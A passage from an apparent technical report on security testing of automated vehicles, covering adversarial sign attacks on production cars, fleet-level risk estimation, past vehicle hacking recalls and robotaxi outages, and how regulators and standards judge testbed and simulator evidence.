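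Each of the two successful attacks worked with only one of the two substitute models, and the model was different for each attack. If the team had used only YOLOv5, they would have concluded that C2 resists Robust Physical Perturbations. An attacker can design patterns on many substitutes and keep whichever works, so a failed transfer from one model is weak evidence of resistance.

The 51.6% and 6.67% figures also measure different things. The original papers mostly averaged results over individual camera frames, whereas the car test counted whole approaches to a sign. Part of the drop may come from this stricter measure rather than from the difference between research models and production software.

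### Cars that remember signs

One likely reason why hiding a sign from these cars is hard is that they can keep it in memory after it disappears from view. The team parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after a minute, and cleared a stop sign from the display only after passing its position. Trackers in research stacks typically drop a hidden object after at most three seconds.

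This memory makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect and store a sign on its approach, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To fake one, it has to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

The table gives the results for ten chances.

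| Success at each chance | Hiding a sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% |

An attack that works 90% of the time would therefore hide a sign on only about one approach in three, but would almost certainly make the car display a false one. Like the earlier calculation for runs of missed detections, this assumes the ten chances are independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, both probabilities would be 90%.

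Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks. C1 showed no memory in any trial, yet all six attacks on its stop-sign function failed. C2 did have memory, and it was the only car on which any attack succeeded. Differences between the two cars' detectors probably matter more, but nobody outside the companies can check.

### New scores for old attacks

To include memory in tests on research models, Wang, Xie and colleagues proposed two new measures, one for hiding and one for faking. They divide the distance $d$ at which the detector normally finds the sign into $n$ equal stretches and measure the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack hides the sign in each. If a car at speed $v$ needs a time $t$ to store a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so, and the estimated success rate for hiding is

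$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Because the formula multiplies the results for each stretch, a low result in one stretch can make the whole attack likely to fail. Robust Physical Perturbations hid the sign from the model it was designed for in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames at five to ten meters. For a car at 30 mph that needs half a second to store a sign, the formula gives a success rate of about 2%.

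The team averaged their estimates over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table compares these estimates for stop signs with the older measure, the average share of frames.

| Attack | Known model, frames | Known model, estimate | Six other models, frames | Six other models, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
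| Seeing Isn't Believing | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Fooling the Eyes | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

By the new measure, two of the three attacks would rarely hide a sign from a car with memory, even if the attacker knew the detector completely. Oddly, both have higher estimated success rates against the six other models than against the known one. Averaging across the six may explain this, since an attack that hid the sign from one model at every distance and never from the rest would still score about 17%.

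The new measures also reversed the ranking of two versions of the Seeing Isn't Believing attack, one that hides signs and one that fakes them. Judged by frames, hiding looked about three times as effective as faking on the known model. With memory included, the estimated effectiveness on that model is 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. Against the six other models, it is 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking.

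Nested AE is designed to make a fake sign work over a greater range by placing a pattern for short distances inside one for long distances. Adding it to Robust Physical Perturbations raised the average share of frames with a detection by 22%. The estimated success rate barely changed, from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern almost always produced at least one detection that a car could store in memory.

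These estimates are calculations for research models, and the car tests don't fully agree with them. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 meters. If it can store a sign in half a second, it has about 27 chances to do so. An attack with a 90% chance of blocking each one independently would hide the sign on only about 6% of approaches. Yet two attacks hid the stop sign from C2 in all three trials. Either they worked almost perfectly at every distance, or their successes were far from independent.

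The team did not try to fake signs on the four cars. A 2024 paper by some of the same authors had tested fake signs on one Tesla model, but tried each attack only once. How much easier it is to fake signs on production cars is therefore still a prediction.

### How far the 30 combinations reach

With only three runs per combination, the true success rate could be as low as 37% where all three succeeded, or as high as 63% where all three failed. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, because the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach and the outcome never varied between runs of the same combination. They also point out that 30 runs per combination would have taken more than ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed.

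The 6.67% would not be a general success rate even with more runs, because the 30 combinations are not a random sample of cars, signs or attacks. The rate would have been 17% (two in 12) if the team had tested only stop signs, and zero if it had left out C2.

The low speed may have helped the cars resist the attacks. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters before the sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph, giving the car more time to detect and remember the sign. An attack that failed on the roof might therefore succeed on a road. All the tests also took place in bright sunlight, and the results could differ at dusk or in rain.

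The cars had driver assistance, with a person responsible for driving, and the team measured what appeared on the display, so a stop sign missing from the display doesn't show that the car would have failed to stop. The results are even weaker evidence about robotaxis, which often combine cameras with LiDAR and detailed maps. In PASS, a map that listed the stop sign was enough to make the simulated car stop when driving at 10 mph. A map could not have helped the four cars, because the team had put up the signs temporarily on a roof.

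The team reported the findings to all the manufacturers and agreed not to identify the cars. So an owner of one of the five listed models can't tell whether their car is C2, and outside researchers can't check whether C2's manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

### Production cameras and manufacturers' replies

Some studies of production cars test only part of the product. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether flashing emergency lights could prevent driver-assistance systems from detecting a vehicle. They recorded video with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, the camera of another manufacturer's car and five add-on systems. In one 30-second recording from the Tesla, four open detectors recognized a parked car with more than 90% confidence while its emergency lights were off. When the lights came on, the detectors' confidence fluctuated, at times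 falling below 40% in three of them. The effect appeared mainly in the dark.

The recordings show that the Tesla's camera does not remove the disturbance, but not how Tesla's software responds to it, because the team had no access to that software and used open detectors instead. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their work began with 16 crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles while Autopilot was on, and they warn that the actual technical causes of those crashes may differ from what they found.

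The US road-safety regulator NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla thanked the team but said adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty program, which pays researchers for reporting security flaws.

Tesla had made a similar distinction in 2019, after researchers at the Chinese company Tencent studied its Autopilot. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the Tencent team switched on a Tesla's wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car, and found that stickers on the road could make the software detect a false lane. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, a Tesla spokesperson said the company had already fixed the main vulnerability, which concerned the steering system, with updates in 2017 and 2018. The spokesperson said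 the other findings all relied on an artificially altered environment. Every attack with a printed sign or a sticker relies on one. The spokesperson therefore explained which reports Tesla considers its responsibility, but not whether its cars would resist such attacks.

Researchers can test attacks on a car's mobile connection without a substitute model because the car has to follow public network standards. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) reports tests on a Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck. Both were vulnerable to a fake base station, and text messages could reach them without the driver noticing. When the test network rejected the car's communication unit, the unit typically tried to reconnect five or more times before giving up. These results come directly from production hardware, but they concern only the car's connection, not its driving.

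Outsiders can also measure how a closed product drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving at the Mcity test facility. The researchers used a dummy car and a dummy child on low, remotely controlled platforms that a real car can drive over without damage. Full Self-Driving drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten cases, five in each of two scenarios. The test didn't include an attacker, and even for ordinary driving, ten passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Researchers could use the same method to test an attack by adding an altered sign or a striped obstacle and repeating each run with an ordinary one. They could then see whether the car brakes, which the dashboard display alone can't show.

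## What can a testbed result say about a deployed fleet?

Nearly every test so far involved one vehicle or one rig, but carmakers and taxi operators make decisions about thousands of vehicles. Suppose researchers attack the driverless taxi's LiDAR on a rig and hide a pedestrian from it in 90% of runs. An attacker would still have to overcome several other obstacles before anyone on a road got hurt, so the result doesn't mean that 90% of the operator's taxis are in danger.

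### From one rig to 10,000 taxis

For a fleet of $N$ taxis, the expected number of crashes is

$$N \times v \times r \times s \times u \times c$$

Here $v$ is the share of taxis with the tested hardware and software version, $r$ is the share of those that the attacker can reach, and $s$ is the attack's success rate in the field. $u$ is the share of successful attacks that the operator fails to detect and stop in time, and $c$ is the share of those that end in a crash. The table uses hypothetical numbers for one month of roadside laser attacks.

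| Step | Hypothetical share | Taxis left |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | | 10,000 |
| Taxi has the tested sensor and software version | 40% | 4,000 |
| Taxi passes the attacker's laser | 5% | 200 |
| Attack works in the field | 30% | 60 |
| Operator does not stop it in time | 50% | 30 |
| Taxi crashes | 10% | 3 |

Each share applies only to the taxis that remain after the row above. The 30%, for example, is the success rate among taxis that have the vulnerable sensor and drive past the laser.

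The rig provides evidence for only one row, and its 90% is a laboratory figure. The example assumes 30% because a moving taxi is harder to aim at. Using 90% would triple the estimate to nine crashes. The operator can look up how many taxis have the tested version, but outsiders usually can't. The share an attacker can reach depends on routes and traffic, and the chance of stopping the attack depends on the operator's staff and monitoring software.

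Errors in these five shares multiply. If each share could be half or twice its assumed value, the result could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 96 crashes, so giving a single number would greatly overstate what anyone knows.

### When one flaw reaches every vehicle

Multiplying fleet-wide shares also gives the wrong answer when they depend on each other. Suppose half of the fleet has the vulnerable version, and the attacker can reach half of the fleet. Multiplying the two gives a quarter. But if the operator uses the vulnerable version only in one city and the attacker works there, the attacker can reach every vulnerable taxi, or half of the fleet. An attacker in the other city would reach none of the vulnerable taxis, so a well-informed attacker would choose the first city.

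Even a correct average doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose, again hypothetically, that an attacker has a 0.1% chance in a given month of taking over the server that sends software updates to the fleet, and could then crash 3,000 taxis. The expected number of crashes is three, the same as for the laser. But the laser causes crashes largely independently of each other, so more than ten would happen in only about 0.03% of months, while the server attack would cause none in 99.9% of months and 3,000 in the rest. The standard deviation is about 1.7 crashes for the laser and 95 for the server attack.

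One demonstration can also prove more when vehicles share a flaw. If a server treats all taxis alike, a successful attack on one is good evidence that the rest are vulnerable. The same was true of the CAN XL flaws, which came from the standard itself. But the printed signs fooled only one of four production cars, so their success against that car was not good evidence about the others.

A testbed with one vehicle usually leaves out four features of a fleet:

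- operator servers: the computers that assign trips, collect data and send commands
- remote assistance: the staff who help a taxi or its passengers from a distance
- map and software updates: files that many vehicles download within a short time
- mixed versions: older and newer hardware and software in use at the same time

An update can remove a safeguard from every vehicle in a fleet. In PASS, a map that listed the stop sign made the car stop despite the attack. If an attacker deleted the sign from the operator's map, every taxi that downloaded the map would lose this protection. A rig with a fixed copy of the map would not reveal the problem.

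### The 2015 Jeep recall

The 2015 Jeep recall is a well-documented example of a shared flaw. Security researchers had shown that they could remotely control vehicle systems through a Jeep's radio, which also provides navigation and a mobile connection. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the regulator received the researchers' report on July 20. The mobile network provider closed the open connection on July 22, and Fiat Chrysler reported a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles on July 23. The recall included Chrysler, Dodge and Ram models as well as Jeeps because they all had one of two radio models. NHTSA also planned to ask the radio's manufacturer whether it had supplied similar units for other vehicles.

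A simulator that runs only driving software would have missed this flaw because it has no radio. A bench with a brake ECU would also have missed it, because its attack node is already connected to the CAN bus. A bench with the production radio, connected to a test mobile network, could have revealed the open connection. But it couldn't have shown whether remote attackers could reach that connection, because that depended on how the mobile provider ran its network.

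*Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a notice from the FBI's internet crime center (IC3), describes a study in which researchers spent several months working with a whole, unaltered car bought directly from a dealer.

The researchers also tried to estimate how many vehicles were vulnerable, and their paper, IOActive's *Remote Car Hacking* (2015), shows how difficult this is for outsiders. In one scan of the mobile network, they found 2,695 vehicles and 21 duplicates. They did not attack these vehicles. Biologists use such repeat sightings to estimate animal populations, since fewer repeats suggest a larger population. The formula subtracts one from each count of vehicles and two from the number of repeats:

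$$\frac{2{,}694 \times 2{,}694}{19} \approx 382{,}000$$

With a margin of one standard deviation, the estimate was 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles, at most about a third of the number recalled. It may be low because the formula assumes every vehicle is equally likely to turn up. A car that is on the road all day turns up more often than one in a garage, which adds repeats and makes the population look smaller. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the recall covered all vehicles with the affected radios, including any that were offline.

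IOActive also warned that a compromised car could search for other vulnerable cars and infect them. Each infection would then put more vehicles within reach, so a fixed share $r$ would underestimate the danger.

### How long a fleet stays vulnerable

Closing the mobile connection was quick, but it may not have covered all vehicles, according to the recall text reproduced in *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*. It also didn't repair the radios, so owners had to install an update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. The table shows the recall progress recorded in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

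| Report filed | Vehicles with a recorded remedy | Share of recall | Vehicles remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% | 879,071 |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% | 448,644 |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% | 281,950 |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% | 56,827 |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% | 19,220 |

A year after the recall, about 282,000 vehicles had no recorded remedy, including a few thousand that had been scrapped, exported or stolen. A test on a repaired car could have shown that the update worked, but not that the fleet was safe. A taxi operator that owns its vehicles can update them much faster, but it still has more than one software version on the road during the update.

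Equipment from other companies makes a fleet more varied. In *Fast and Vulnerable*, Foster, Prudhomme and colleagues (2015) studied aftermarket telematics units, which connect a car to a mobile network but don't come from the carmaker. An attacker could find these units remotely, take them over and then control the vehicle. A rig built from the carmaker's parts wouldn't include such a unit, and the carmaker can't easily repair one.

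### Flaws in company websites

In 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and others found two flaws in systems outside the vehicles. *Hacking Kia* describes one of them, a weakness in a website for Kia dealers. It let an outsider who knew only a car's license plate send commands to nearly any Kia made after 2013. The commands could locate a car, lock or unlock it, start it or shut it off, and sound its horn, but they could not steer or brake it.

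What an attacker could do depended on each car's equipment. All of these commands worked on a 2021 Forte EX, for example, but none worked on a 2021 Forte GT, so a tester who happened to choose the GT would have found nothing.

The second flaw was in a portal for Subaru's staff. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* reports that this flaw gave the researchers access to vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start or stop a car, lock or unlock it, and see where it had been over the past year. With a friend's permission, they unlocked her car, and she received no notification.

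No vehicle testbed would have found either flaw, however realistic the vehicle. The cars worked as intended when they obeyed a valid command from the company's server, but the server accepted requests from unauthorized people. One testbed described earlier connects a model car to a simulated control center, but its attacker alters messages in transit, whereas the Kia and Subaru commands were genuine. Testers would have had to examine the dealer and staff websites to find these flaws.

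The carmakers' response times also varied widely. Subaru fixed its flaw about 16 hours after the report, while Kia took about nine weeks to confirm a fix. An attacker who had found both flaws on the day they were reported would have had almost 100 times as long to use the one at Kia. Curry reports no malicious use of either flaw. Curry's group had earlier found flaws at several carmakers that would have allowed similar commands to an estimated 15.5 million vehicles.

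### Robotaxi fleets that stopped without a known attacker

Robotaxis depend on remote servers even more than private cars do. On the evening of March 31, 2026, vehicles from Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, put the number at about 80 to 100, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100. According to ifeng, the vehicles had lost contact with the company's cloud servers and followed their emergency rule of stopping where they were. Several cars hit stationary taxis, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

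The police's preliminary finding was a system failure, which points to a fault rather than an attack. But in September, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (FintecDaily, 2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the cause, although it had resumed service in outer districts in August. If the cause was a lost connection, an attacker who blocked that connection might produce the same result. The event is therefore useful evidence about the consequences of such an attack, but not about how easy it would be to carry out.

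In Wuhan, the danger came from where the taxis stopped and how many stopped at once. A test of a single taxi could have missed this. If an engineer on a test track cuts the connection and the taxi stops, the test looks like a success. Stopping is certainly better than what happened in Roberts's experiment, where a model car kept driving into a wall.

Remote assistance also worked badly. One passenger said the emergency button repeatedly disconnected and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service (ifeng, 2026, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*). A test with one taxi and one helper can't show whether a support center can handle a hundred emergencies at once.

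The incident affected the rest of the industry. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that China was authorizing robotaxis again after a suspension of several months. A draft mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June, requires vehicles to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their own systems. To test this properly, an operator would have to disconnect many vehicles at once, in real or simulated traffic.

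On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that the stranded cars also blocked traffic. A testbed would be unlikely to reproduce these failures because they depend on how long many cars wait and how much charge they have left.

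Other faults came from the driving software. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall after several Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closures into construction sites. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports another recall in November, for problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct the traffic. Waymo addressed the second recall with a software update.

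These faults matter for security even though none of the reports describes an attack. The recalls covered so many vehicles because the vehicles share driving software, and an attacker who knew of such a fault could try to recreate the conditions that trigger it.

### Simulating a fleet and its traffic

Researchers can study some of these effects by simulating many vehicles together. *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)* (Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a testbed that does this. Simulating an entire city in CARLA would take too much computing power, so CARLA simulates only a single road or junction in detail, including the camera and LiDAR data. A simpler program, METS-R SIM, moves the traffic everywhere else and dispatches taxis and buses. In one demonstration, the combined simulation handled 1,000 trips in ten simulated minutes.

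The team tried five kinds of attack, the first four in simulation and the last on real communication equipment.

| Attack | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic braking | Attacker controls the first of six vehicles | Vehicles behind brake abruptly; in a test with 100 other vehicles, fewer complete their trips |
| Replayed safety messages | One connected car with nine human drivers behind it | The car brakes for a hazard that isn't there, and the drivers behind slow down too |
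| False route information | 200 trips from JFK airport to Manhattan | No significant delay from false costs |
| Fake bookings | 1,800 requests from one zone in ten minutes | Idle taxis gather on the way to that zone |
| Message flood | Roadside unit receives up to 1,000 messages a second | Delays above 500 messages a second, lost messages at 1,000 |

Fleet simulation can capture effects that a single-vehicle test would miss. In the braking attack, a test of one following car would record how hard it braked, but not that vehicles elsewhere failed to complete their trips. The fake bookings don't require a flaw in any vehicle, so a single-vehicle testbed could not reproduce them.

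The route attack succeeded but did little harm. The attacker falsified the routing weights of major bridges and a tunnel, making them 10,000 times as high, yet the number of arriving vehicles remained high. The test included only 200 trips, very few for New York, so it doesn't show that such attacks are harmless. Thousands of diverted vehicles might block the remaining routes.

Many inputs are still assumptions. In the simulated attacks on routes and bookings, the tester gives the attacker the necessary access. This sets vulnerability, reach and success in the earlier chain to 100%, so the simulation calculates only the consequences. It also includes no operator who notices the attack and responds. The effect of fake bookings depends on the dispatch rules in METS-R SIM, but a commercial operator may use other rules or block accounts that keep canceling rides.

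The study also simplifies communications. Ukkusuri and colleagues explored adding a radio network simulator but had not fully connected it, so their simulated messages lack realistic delays and losses. In the hardware test, the attacker was already on the same local network, and the receiver had no limit on incoming messages. The team wrote the receiving program in Python for the experiment, so a production unit might start to fail at a very different message rate.

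Ukkusuri and colleagues call these experiments proofs of concept and leave systematic validation over repeated runs to future work. For example, they name passenger waiting time and empty miles as measures for the booking attack but give no values for either. The results are therefore better evidence that an effect can spread through a fleet than of its likely size. Researchers could check the simulated effects against the Wuhan incident by stopping 100 simulated taxis on the same roads and comparing the resulting congestion with traffic records from that evening.

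### No successful attack in 300 runs

An operator might also argue in the other direction: no attack succeeded on the rig, so the fleet is secure. Statistics supports only a much narrower claim. For a large number $n$ of independent runs without a failure, the earlier formula for the highest compatible failure rate $p$ at 95% confidence simplifies to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, and for 300 runs it gives a limit of about 1%.

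If each of 10,000 taxis met the tested situation once a day, a failure rate of up to 1% would mean up to 100 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. One rig would need about 68 years to complete them at the 12 minutes per run that Yuan and Kurdahi allow.

The rule also applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. If all 300 runs used one software version in dry weather, they provide no such limit for rain or for the next version. Testing 300 identical taxis instead of one doesn't help much, because they all share the same programming errors.

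An adversary who chooses the conditions makes the rule irrelevant. Suppose a taxi always fails in one of 1,000 equally common conditions and never in the others. The chance that 300 random runs miss this condition is

$$0.999^{300} \approx 74\%$$

If the tests miss the condition that causes a failure, the tester will correctly report a failure rate below 1%, but an attacker who can create that condition could exploit it on every taxi with the same software. The attacker can also study the software for likely mistakes before trying anything on a road, rather than searching at random.

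The Jeep case shows that a fleet with a clean record can still be vulnerable. When NHTSA opened its inquiry, its records contained no complaints, crashes or injuries from the flaw among 1.4 million vehicles. Applying the rule of three to those vehicles would have put the failure rate below about two in a million. Yet the researchers, after several months of work on an ordinary car, had found a flaw that led to the recall of all of them.

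## What must be shown before an assessor can rely on a testbed result?

In many countries, a government authority has to approve a new car model before the manufacturer can sell it, so there are no records yet of the model in use. The authority, or a testing organization it appoints, acts as the assessor. It tests only a sample of the security measures. For the rest, it relies on the manufacturer's evidence, much of which may come from testbeds.

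### UN Regulation 155 and the cybersecurity standard

UN Regulation 155 (R155) is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It has been mandatory for every new vehicle in the European Union since July 7, 2024, and for new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 1, 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle security company VicOne.

Approval takes two steps. The authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, the company's process for finding and treating risks, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then assesses each vehicle type. The Italian Type Approval Authority's procedures (2022) include a separate report form for each step.

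The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to perform "appropriate and sufficient testing" to check whether their security measures work. They must describe the tests and results in their application, and the authority must refuse approval if the tests fall short. But the regulation doesn't define "appropriate" or "sufficient", and it sets no criteria for simulators or HiL rigs.

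The authority's own tests are narrower in purpose. The authority takes a vehicle of the type and checks that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented, concentrating on the highest risks. If the documents state that the brake ECU rejects unauthenticated messages, the authority can send some and see whether the ECU ignores them. This confirms that the measure exists, but not that it would stop an attacker who has taken over another ECU and has a valid key. The manufacturer would normally have to provide evidence of that.

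Each authority also sets its own minimum performance levels. It has to share them with the other authorities through a secure database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them, and the others can comment. If they can't agree, a UN working party decides on a common interpretation. Until then, the same rig results might satisfy one authority but not another. Countries in the agreement recognize each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could have a reason to apply where the requirements are lowest.

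Whether R155 covers an altered stop sign is debatable. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a printed pattern doesn't touch the car's electronics. A manufacturer could argue that such attacks are out of scope, much as Tesla did about its bug bounty program. An authority could reply that the risk assessment must include "any other relevant risk" besides those the regulation lists.

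Many manufacturers use the ISO/SAE 21434 standard, published in 2021, to meet R155. *AutoGuardX* describes it as covering a vehicle's life from the first threat analysis through validation to decommissioning, mainly through controls on the company's processes. Compliance is therefore evidence that a company has an orderly way of choosing and reviewing its tests, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular simulator reproduces a laser attack correctly.

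### New rules for automated driving

In June 2026, countries adopted identical rules for automated driving in separate votes under two international agreements. AFP reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, and all of them approved the rules. Their version is UN Regulation 185 (R185). The version under the 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, is Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26).

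R185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A United Nations (2026) notice of July 30 gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. GTR 26 does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and to give a written reason if it can't.

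Both versions address testbeds much more directly than R155 does. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). They must also submit a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the March draft, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Under that draft, authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence was not convincing. A June proposal, listed in *ADS* (2026) on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and the programs connected to it.

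Some vehicle regulations already address the credibility of simulators. UNECE rules for driver-assistance systems include an annex of principles for judging virtual toolchains, and European Union rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for assessing the results these toolchains produce.

The new rules leave much to the assessor's judgment. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in R185 had no matching assessment provisions. Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN rules. A GlobalAutoRegs summary lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins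 among the unresolved issues.

### The United States and China

Neither country belongs to the 1958 agreement, so R155 and R185 don't apply there directly, but manufacturers that export to Europe have to comply with them. In January 2026, the US regulator NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft of GTR 26, including on conflicts with existing US safety standards. In July it opened a comment period, which runs until July 31, 2027, for an update of its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including one on advanced test methods but none specifically about cybersecurity. NHTSA's separate best practices for vehicle cybersecurity recommend measures such as secure communications and incident logs but are not binding.

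China helped lead the drafting of GTR 26 and is preparing mandatory national standards that build on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). These standards will set more detailed technical requirements than GTR 26 for Level 3 and 4 automated driving systems, which drive without constant supervision but only under defined conditions. China also has a mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024.

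### A scheme for qualifying simulators

On October 7, 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for judging whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The scheme can support evidence for R185 approval but does not replace the regulation's own requirements.

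The scheme qualifies an environment at three levels. For the simulated taxi at the crossing, they might work as follows.

| Level | Question an assessor might ask | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the simulated taxi brake like the real one? | The simulated brakes respond too quickly |
| Development process | How did the developers check each new version of the simulator? | An update changed the camera images and nobody compared them with the old ones |
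| Use | Did the testers stay within the conditions for which the simulator is suitable? | They ran night scenes in a simulator checked only in daylight |

The levels complement each other. A simulator that performs well in one comparison can get worse with the next update if its developers have no reliable process. Even an accurate, well-maintained simulator gives misleading results when testers use it for the wrong purpose.

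The published text of ISO (2026) does not apply to the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's motion, or to the evaluation of the driving system. A qualified simulator may therefore contain a camera model that needs its own validation, and a car can still fail when tested in a qualified simulator. The published scope covers open-loop and closed-loop virtual environments but doesn't mention HiL rigs. An earlier draft from ISO (2026) gave software-in-the-loop as an example of what it covered.

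### Is a simulator qualified for ordinary driving also qualified for attacks?

None of these texts clearly answers this question, so the answer below is inferred. The scope of ISO/PAS 34506 doesn't mention attacks, and R155 covers attacks but has no criteria for simulators.

Qualifying a test tool for ordinary driving probably doesn't qualify it for testing attacks, because qualification normally applies to a particular use. ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* explains that under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, engineers have to specify a test tool's use cases and show that the tool meets the specifications. If the specified use is ordinary driving, an attack is a new use that needs its own evidence.

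A simulated camera might agree almost perfectly with a real one in 10,000 ordinary street scenes, none of which contains a bright light aimed straight at the lens. The real camera responds to such a light with glare, internal reflections and an automatic change of exposure, but the simulated camera may reproduce none of these effects. The comparison is valid for ordinary streets, but it does not test whether the two cameras agree when an attacker shines a light into the lens.

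Excluding sensor models widens this gap, because simulated attacks on cameras and LiDARs depend on those models. Qualification still helps with security tests, however. If the simulator's braking and timing are accurate in ordinary driving, a tester can usually keep relying on them in an attack that affects only the camera. The tester then needs extra evidence covering the attack, the sensor's response to it and any unusual driving that follows, such as a sudden swerve.

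### One claim and the evidence for it

Suppose the maker of the driverless taxi tells an assessor, "This vehicle still stops when its camera is attacked." In this form, nobody could test the claim, because it doesn't specify the attack, the speed or what the taxi stops for. A testable version might read:

> The taxi, running software version 4.1, approaches a crossing at 30 km/h on a dry road at night. Someone at least ten meters away shines a handheld light of a stated maximum power into its front camera. The taxi stops before a pedestrian in at least 95% of these approaches.

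The table lists the evidence an assessor would need for this claim and the wrong verdicts each item could catch. The list is based on problems in earlier tests, and no regulation prescribes it in this form.

| Evidence | False confidence it could catch | False alarm it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | A result at walking pace passes for one at city speeds | A few missed frames pass for a collision |
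| Which of the six parts were real | The simulator gave the taxi the pedestrian's true position | The pedestrian looked unnatural to the detector |
| Software versions | Taxis on the road lack the tested defense | The failure occurs only in an outdated version |
| Runs without the attack | The taxi stops at this crossing even when it is empty | The taxi misses the pedestrian just as often without the light |
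| Measured attack model | The simulated light is weaker than a real one | The simulated attacker never loses aim |
| Repeated runs with uncertainty | Ten passes in a row were luck | One failure came from a flaky simulator |
| Attacker who adapts to the defense | The defense stops only attacks its designers knew | None |
| Physical spot checks | The real taxi fails where the simulated one stopped | The real taxi stops where the simulated one failed |
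| Conditions not covered | Readers assume that the result includes rain | Readers assume that a failure at night also happens by day |

#### What was real, and which version was it?

Suppose the maker used a HiL rig with the taxi's real computer and simulated the other five parts. The rig can show how the production software reacts on production hardware, including delays. But the light enters through the camera, which was simulated, so using the real computer adds no evidence that the images were right.

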